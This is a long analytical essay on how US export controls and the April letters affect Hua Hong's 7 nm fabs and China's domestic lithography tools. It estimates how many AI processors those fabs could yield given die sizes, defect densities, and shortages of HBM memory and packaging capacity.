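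In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng was due to produce 12 machines by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Adding this target to the earlier one could count the same machines twice, because Potkin found that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, and both reports may well describe one programme. The larger figure may include prototypes, or the target may have risen over the summer.

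ASML delivers about 130 immersion systems in a typical year, so even 12 machines would be few, and five is a small number to call "mass production". Tom's Hardware expected the first units to go to fabs for validation, in which a fab checks a machine against an existing one before using it to make products. Nobody has published how many wafers an hour the Chinese scanner can process or how accurately it aligns one layer with another. Multi-patterning depends heavily on alignment because each cut has to land on a line only a few nanometres wide.

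The Financial Times likened the Yuliangsheng prototype to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. In theory that machine could make 7 nm chips, but ASML designed the later NXT:2000i for the job, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Hua Hong's first scanner at Fab 6, the 1980Di of 2018, is also a newer design than the 1950i, so a Chinese scanner installed there now would probably be the fab's least capable immersion machine.

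Accounts of what SMIC is doing with its test machine differ. Techzine wrote that SMIC was using multi-patterning to make chips at the 7 nm level. TrendForce's fuller summary of the Financial Times report said that engineers were testing the machine on less complex chips while they refined it. Both accounts could be true if SMIC is printing 7 nm test patterns but not making saleable chips. *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German research institute on China, cautioned that testing and volume production can be years apart. SMIC reportedly planned to use domestic scanners in its production lines from 2027.

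The machine also contains foreign parts. It reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss of Germany, although Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources suggested that the lenses could have come through China's second-hand market. That market might supply enough lenses for a dozen machines, but probably not for a growing industry. The light source is another weak point, because Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate that market. According to Tom's Hardware, late deliveries of Japanese components limited the 2026 plan to about five machines.

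Huawei is trying to fill these gaps. Its investment arm, Habo, has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which develops light sources. Huawei also helps suppliers get their machines into fabs, including its own production lines. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan called this "a project management role" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, the company from which Yuliangsheng emerged.

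SMEE's progress is less clear. According to a post on the Chinese financial site East Money, the company said at SEMICON China 2026 that its 28 nm immersion machine was in the last stage of customer validation. Tom's Hardware wrote in August that the 28 nm model SMEE announced in 2023 had never gone into use. Both reports could be true if the machine is still in validation, but SMEE has missed expectations before.

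Electron beams can also write fine patterns without EUV or a mask. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that they are far too slow for making AI chips in volume because the beam has to draw the pattern point by point.

For Hua Hong, then, the domestic scanners are mainly a backup in case it loses access to ASML. The Information's sources named the listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, as a recipient, and its 40 nm lines could also use an immersion machine, so a delivery might not go to Fab 6. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and the Dutch government stops ASML's sales and servicing, even a mediocre domestic scanner would become much more useful at Fab 8a.

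### Do the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

A toolmaker improves its machines by seeing how they fail in a working fab. Before the controls, a Chinese fab had little reason to help, since one bad machine could ruin millions of dollars' worth of wafers and the fab could buy a reliable one from Lam or Applied. Lin argues that the American restrictions changed this by forcing Chinese fabs to work more closely with domestic suppliers. A report that TechRadar covered in September reached a similar conclusion. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, wrote that the report found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

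The timing supports them. The domestic share of equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in roughly the three years after the US imposed its broad controls in October 2022. Much of that growth must have come from fabs making older chips, which could still legally buy most American tools. Some of these fabs presumably chose Chinese machines because they feared being restricted next.

The controls are only one reason Chinese toolmakers have grown. China's main national chip funds began investing in 2014, long before the US restricted tools for whole classes of Chinese fab, and have since invested more than 686 billion yuan, according to MERICS. The 50% rule would also raise the domestic share even without US restrictions. Without the controls, Chinese toolmakers would probably have grown more slowly, though nobody can say by how much, and Chinese fabs would have had better machines in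 the meantime.

UBS estimated that Chinese lithography was roughly where ASML was in about 2004, and that Chinese machines would need several more years to approach ASML's productivity, Techzine reported. The best domestic scanner depends on foreign lenses, and Chinese photoresist for immersion work has a tiny share of the market. SMIC is testing Yuliangsheng's machines but still relies on ASML for production. After four years of strong incentives, China has good substitutes for some American tools but poor ones for others.

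Sceptics have also been wrong about this industry. In January 2024 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, predicted that SMIC could not produce advanced chips in commercially meaningful volumes without EUV because, he told Bloomberg, "the yield is going to kill you." SMIC's yields were still weak in 2026, but it was supplying Huawei with processors and earning record revenue. State backing and captive customers can keep a chipmaker in business at yields that would bankrupt an ordinary one.

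People on both sides could accept this evidence and still disagree because they care about different years. The letters can reduce Hua Hong's advanced output in 2027, when few good alternatives to KLA exist, and still help a Chinese rival to KLA by 2032. The long-run effect deserves less weight here because the April letters added only a little to an existing push for Chinese tools. SiCarrier was already working at Fab 6 in 2025, and the 50% rule already applied to new capacity.

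### The cost to American toolmakers

The three companies' shares fell by 3% to 6% on the day of the Reuters story, but their later results show no obvious damage:

| Company | China's share of revenue around the time of the letters | Later quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lam | 34% | $6.72 billion (June), a record |
| KLA | 24.3% | $3.66 billion (June), a record; $4.14 billion (September) |
| Applied | About 30% | $9.12 billion (fiscal third quarter), a record |

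The Applied share comes from TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). The later revenue figures come from Lam Research (2026), KLA (2026), I-Connect007 and Applied Materials (2026).

One of Freifeld's sources warned that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant that was under construction or retooling for more advanced chips. Those descriptions fit 8a and Fab 6. A rough calculation suggests that "billions" is possible but on the high side. If 8a cost as much as Fab 6's original budget, about $5.6 billion, and machines made up three-quarters of that, the tools would cost $4.2 billion. The 50% rule would leave at most $2.1 billion for foreign suppliers, a good part of which would go to ASML and Tokyo Electron. American companies might then lose around $1 billion over several years. A large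 7 nm plant would cost much more, and officials may relax the rule for advanced lines, so the loss could be several times higher.

In 2025 Applied forecast that a US rule covering the affiliates of blacklisted companies would cost it $600 million in fiscal 2026. Washington suspended the rule after talks between Trump and Xi, and the suspension restored about the same amount of sales, S and Chakravarty reported for Reuters. Because that rule covered companies all over China, losing sales to two Hua Hong plants would be unlikely to cost Applied more than $600 million in a single year.

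Lam's accounts are the best evidence of what happened after April. China's share of its revenue fell from 34% in the March quarter to 26% in the June quarter, or from roughly $2.0 billion to $1.75 billion. Sales to Chinese-owned customers declined while sales to foreign companies with fabs in China grew, and spending on older nodes in China also fell. Lost orders from Hua Hong could have contributed to the drop. But the chief financial officer, Doug Bettinger, said that China had declined "as we expected it would", and neither he nor the chief executive mentioned Hua Hong or the letters in their prepared remarks. A few large orders can move Lam's quarterly total, so a drop of $250 million has many possible causes.

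Demand elsewhere has more than made up for the loss. Lam forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the September quarter, over 20% more than in the June quarter, as chipmakers around the world expanded to meet demand for AI. When equipment is short, a toolmaker can often sell a machine meant for Shanghai to another customer, but losing the Shanghai orders would matter more in a downturn.

The companies worry more about losing customers permanently. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, complained in late 2025 that foreign rivals were still selling to Chinese companies that Applied could not serve. Once Huali has tuned a 7 nm step to a machine from Tokyo Electron or AMEC, it has little reason to switch back, even if Washington withdraws the letters. Applied or Lam would then lose both the original sale and the years of parts, upgrades and repairs that normally follow.

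## Estimating how many AI chips the two fabs could make

Two people told Reuters in March that Hua Hong plans an initial 7 nm capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, with more later. This is the only reported plan for its 7 nm output, and no figure is known for 8a. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the line could supply enough working dies for roughly 20,000 to 125,000 AI processors a month, depending on die size and yield. China may not have enough memory to finish that many. The estimates for Hua Hong here are calculations from stated assumptions, not forecasts.

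### From wafers to processors

A common approximation for the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is

$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $d$ is the diameter of the wafer and $A$ is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. The formula ignores the narrow gaps that the saw needs and the unusable strip at the wafer's edge, so real counts are slightly lower.

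The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI processor of 2025, uses two dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. For a 300 mm wafer the formula gives

$$N = \frac{70{,}686}{665} - \frac{942}{36.5} \approx 106 - 26 = 80$$

A line that processes 3,000 wafers a month would therefore make 240,000 of these dies, good and bad:

| Yield | Good dies a month | Two-die processors a month | Processors a year |
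|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48,000 | 24,000 | 288,000 |
| 40% | 96,000 | 48,000 | 576,000 |
| 60% | 144,000 | 72,000 | 864,000 |

The range is even wider because "a few thousand" is vague. The line would supply 16,000 processors a month with 2,000 wafers and a 20% yield, and 120,000 with 5,000 wafers and a 60% yield.

For 8a, it is only possible to convert an assumed capacity into a number of processors. At a 40% yield, every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity would produce about 16,000 processors of this size a month. If 8a matched Fab 6's design capacity of 40,000 wafers a month and made only 7 nm AI dies, it could supply 7.7 million processors a year, nearly twice as many as the whole Chinese market bought in 2025. This is an upper limit, not a plausible plan, because multi-patterning takes far more machine time per wafer than 28 nm work does. Still, 8a is a large empty building that could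 eventually matter much more than the first small line at Fab 6.

### Which yield is realistic

Nobody has published a yield for Huali, so the best guide is the yield at SMIC, which has years more experience. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that only about 20% of the largest dies SMIC made for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI processors, were usable.

Epoch AI estimated a similar yield by a different method. It assumed that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, which implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre under the simple yield formula. At that defect density, the yield would be 12% for an 800 mm² die, as Epoch calculated, and 18% for a 665 mm² die. Because the 70% is an assumption, the agreement with the Cambricon figure is only weak support for these estimates.

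For Huali's first year, 20% therefore looks more realistic than 40% for dies of this size, and 60% would be a surprise.

### Smaller dies change the answer

Huawei's current processor, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of only about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield because the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did, with TSMC reportedly having made many of the 910C's dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes Chinese companies combining smaller dies with advanced packaging to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

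Biren does not appear to have published a die size for the BR20X, the chip it may be making at Fab 6. The closest stand-in is Biren's BR100, which it presented in 2022 and designed for TSMC's 7 nm process. The BR100 has two dies of about 537 mm² each, but the BR20X could be quite different.

The table below gives the yield and the monthly number of processors from 3,000 wafers at two defect densities. Epoch's example implies the first density, and the second gives a 40% yield for the 910C.

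| Processor | Area of each die | Dies per wafer | At 0.26 defects per cm² | At 0.14 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18%, 21,000 | 40%, 48,000 |
| Biren BR100 | 537 mm² | 102 | 25%, 38,000 | 48%, 73,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35%, 76,000 | 58%, 124,000 |

Making the 950 instead of the 910C produces 2.6 times as many processors at the lower defect density and 3.6 times as many at the higher one. Smaller dies help most when the process is immature, as Huali's is.

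The gain in computing power is smaller. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's rated arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a processor that began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950 equals about half an H100. Epoch's totals imply about 0.8 for the 910C, but the comparison is rough because Epoch had to use a different number format for that chip. At the higher defect density, 3,000 wafers a month would supply about 38,000 H100-equivalents as 950s or 17,000 as 910Cs, a ratio of 2.3.

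Huawei might also have to change the 950's design to make it at Hua Hong. SMIC makes the chip on N+3, its newest 7 nm-class process. If Huali's process is closer to an older SMIC generation, its circuits will be less dense, and Huawei would have to enlarge the dies or remove some of the circuits.

### Three cases for the cutoff

Suppose that Huali planned to start 3,000 wafers a month from January 2027, with 910C-sized dies and a 40% yield. The effect of the American letters in 2027 then depends on how well it copes without the tools:

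| Case | Wafers started in 2027 | Good dies | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huali meets the plan with substitute tools | 36,000 | 1,152,000 | 576,000 processors |
| The plan slips by six months | 18,000 | 576,000 | 288,000 processors |
| The line stalls at test volumes of 100 wafers a month | 1,200 | 38,400 | 19,200 processors |

The six-month delay would reduce output by 576,000 dies, enough for 288,000 processors. At a 20% yield, the loss would be half as large. The third case, a stall, is less likely than the other two at Fab 6, where Huali can reassign machines from its 28 nm lines. A stall is more plausible at 8a, but the loss there can't be estimated without a planned capacity figure.

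These totals count dies by the date the wafers enter the fab, and finished processors come much later. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If Huali is equally slow, wafers started in January 2027 would become processors in September. Even if production starts on time, only the wafers started from January to April would be finished by the end of the year, enough for about 192,000 processors. If production starts six months late, the first processors would arrive in March 2028.

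A delay also means more lost dies if the line grows. If Huali were on course for 10,000 wafers a month, six months of lost production at that size would be 1.92 million dies.

The cutoff could also lower the yield without delaying the start, particularly because KLA's inspection machines are hard to replace. A fall in yield from 40% to 30% would mean 24,000 fewer working dies a month, or 288,000 a year. That is half the loss from the six-month delay, but it would recur every year until Huali fixed the problem. Outsiders might never notice, since the fab would appear to be on schedule.

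### How the line compares with SMIC

Estimates of China's existing 7 nm capacity differ by a factor of about three. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave what they called a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But Nikkei's sources said in February that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

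Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with actual output, because a fab can install machines long before it runs them at full speed. The SemiAnalysis figure still looks high, because Tom's Hardware gave a range of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nm and below. If SMIC's 7 nm lines alone accounted for 45,000, at most 5,000 would have been left for everything else in that category.

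Hua Hong's 3,000 wafers would equal 5% of SMIC's 2026 capacity on SemiAnalysis's estimate, or add at least 15% to national output on Nikkei's. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect "fairer pricing". The 93.7% figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older chips, so it does not show how full the 7 nm lines are.

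### How it compares with Huawei's output and China's demand

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's plans have apparently grown. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* earlier reported a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 two-die processors. By March 2026, insiders said Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of one new model alone, the Ascend 950PR, according to RTHK (2026).

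The next table sets a full year of the Hua Hong line beside Epoch's estimates for Huawei and Nvidia:

| | Processors a year | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong, 910C-sized dies, 20% yield | 288,000 | 230,000 |
| Hua Hong, 910C-sized dies, 40% yield | 576,000 | 455,000 |
| Hua Hong, 950-sized dies, 35% yield | 910,000 | 460,000 |
| Huawei, all Ascend models, 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
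| Nvidia, 2026 | 5.9 million | 23 million |

In theory, one small line could supply dies equivalent to a quarter to a half of Huawei's computing output in 2026, but only 1% to 2% of Nvidia's. The six-month delay at a 40% yield would reduce production by about 230,000 H100-equivalents, which is 26% of Huawei's 2026 output and 1% of Nvidia's. Real performance also depends on memory and software, and Epoch expects Huawei's less mature software to widen the gap with Nvidia.

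A few thousand wafers could matter a lot to Huawei because AI processors do not need many. Epoch's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both types. At a 35% yield, SMIC gets about 50 good dies from a wafer, so it would need only around 3,500 wafers a month to make them all. Packaging losses might raise that to 4,400, which is a modest share of even Nikkei's 20,000. Phone processors, other designers' chips and yields worse than 35% could account for much of the rest.

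Investors expect much more from Huawei. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*, Shanghai fund manager Zhao Xi said Huawei can now make tens of thousands of Ascend 950s and 960s a month. Zhao cited market expectations that the number might pass 100,000 and perhaps reach several times that. Zhao was explaining a jump in share prices, so the forecast is better evidence of investors' optimism than of Huawei's production.

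Chinese demand is large enough to absorb anything Hua Hong makes. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI processors to China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 812,000 from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Suppliers other than Nvidia and AMD shipped about 1.64 million. TrendForce expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI processors to grow by more than 83% in 2026, according to the same article. If all 1.64 million grew at that rate, the total would reach about 3 million. The Hua Hong line at a 40% yield would add nearly a fifth to this, and the six-month delay would remove about a tenth.

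Shipments understate demand when supply is short. The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. 정 (2026) reported in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* that in December the founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, called the lack of computing power the biggest constraint on developing its M4 model. The article also reported that Meituan, a food-delivery company, had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese processors. At a 40% yield, the Hua Hong line could supply the logic dies for almost one cluster of that size every month.

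### Memory may run out before wafers

A working logic die must be packaged with memory before a data centre can use it. When a language model writes an answer, the processor rereads the model's stored values for each new piece of text. Ordinary memory is too slow to keep a fast processor busy, so designers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of several memory dies placed right beside the logic dies. Thousands of fine wires connect the stacks to the logic dies through an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon beneath both.

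In December 2024 the US restricted exports of the more advanced kinds of HBM to China. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Samsung shipped more than half of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese designers will then depend on domestic HBM and smuggling in 2027, when Hua Hong is supposed to be increasing its 7 nm output.

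The memory shortage is large even compared with the needs of a small logic line. A 910C has 128 GB of memory, or eight of the stockpiled 16 GB stacks. Supplying 48,000 processors a month would take 384,000 stacks a month, or 4.6 million a year. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors.

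Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how few of its processors use Chinese HBM:

| Processor | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Epoch calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact amount of smuggling because processors with Chinese HBM are only 16% of the total.

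The 950PR also shows that memory limits production less than it once seemed to. In 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million processors in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR to use slower memory for reading the user's prompt, a stage that needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than writing the answer. Its memory carries 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Hua Hong could make dies for more 950PRs even while HBM is scarce. According to Ma, CXMT announced mass production of new low-power memory chips in September. Customers would still need other processors for the answer-writing stage.

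Memory could become less of a constraint by 2028. Epoch's model uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 30,000 memory wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch also noted that Huawei could respond to scarce memory by pairing more computing circuits with each gigabyte, which might make logic wafers the bottleneck. The effect of a delay therefore depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. Losing 576,000 dies in 2027 might mean relatively few lost processors for China, because many of the dies would have waited for memory. The same loss in 2029 could reduce output by nearly the full 288,000 processors.

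Packaging is a smaller problem. A packaging plant joins two logic dies and several memory stacks to the interposer, and one failure can ruin the whole package. If a processor has ten such parts and each joins successfully 98% of the time, about 82% of the packages work. Epoch assumed a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei's earlier processors, which would reduce output from 48,000 processors a month to about 38,000. But China has large packaging companies with decades of experience, such as JCET and Tongfu, so packaging will probably reduce output somewhat without being the main limit. Packaging will get harder as Huawei puts more silicon into each package to make up for its older manufacturing process.

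### Does Hua Hong's share matter?

Few analysts have addressed Hua Hong's share directly. Most of the disagreement is about whether China is short of wafers. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity constrains China more immediately than its ability to design chips. If they are right, any second foundry is valuable. FDD also treated the Hua Hong plants as a worthwhile target, though it conceded that Washington cannot fully prevent China from building up its foundries.

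However, heise online judged that Hua Hong's capacity at the end of 2026 would be enough mainly for small-scale production. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have more than enough logic wafers for Huawei's Ascend chips and memory to run short, which implies that extra logic wafers would add little. Hua Hong may also not be the only newcomer. According to TrendForce, the three fabs serving Huawei in the Financial Times report could together exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines, and a few thousand wafers would be small by comparison.

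"Small-scale" is fair by the standards of a foundry such as TSMC but misleading for AI processors, because they need so few wafers. The memory argument is stronger, at least for 2027. If it holds, the first line at Fab 6 probably matters less to Huawei, which already has priority at SMIC, than to designers with lower priority there.

Biren, for example, would have enough dies for about 75,000 processors a year if Huali gave it just 500 wafers a month, assuming BR100-sized dies and a 25% yield. MetaX, one of Biren's larger domestic rivals, shipped 66,000 processors in 2025. Biren would still need to find memory for its processors, and Epoch assumes that Huawei takes about three-quarters of CXMT's HBM.
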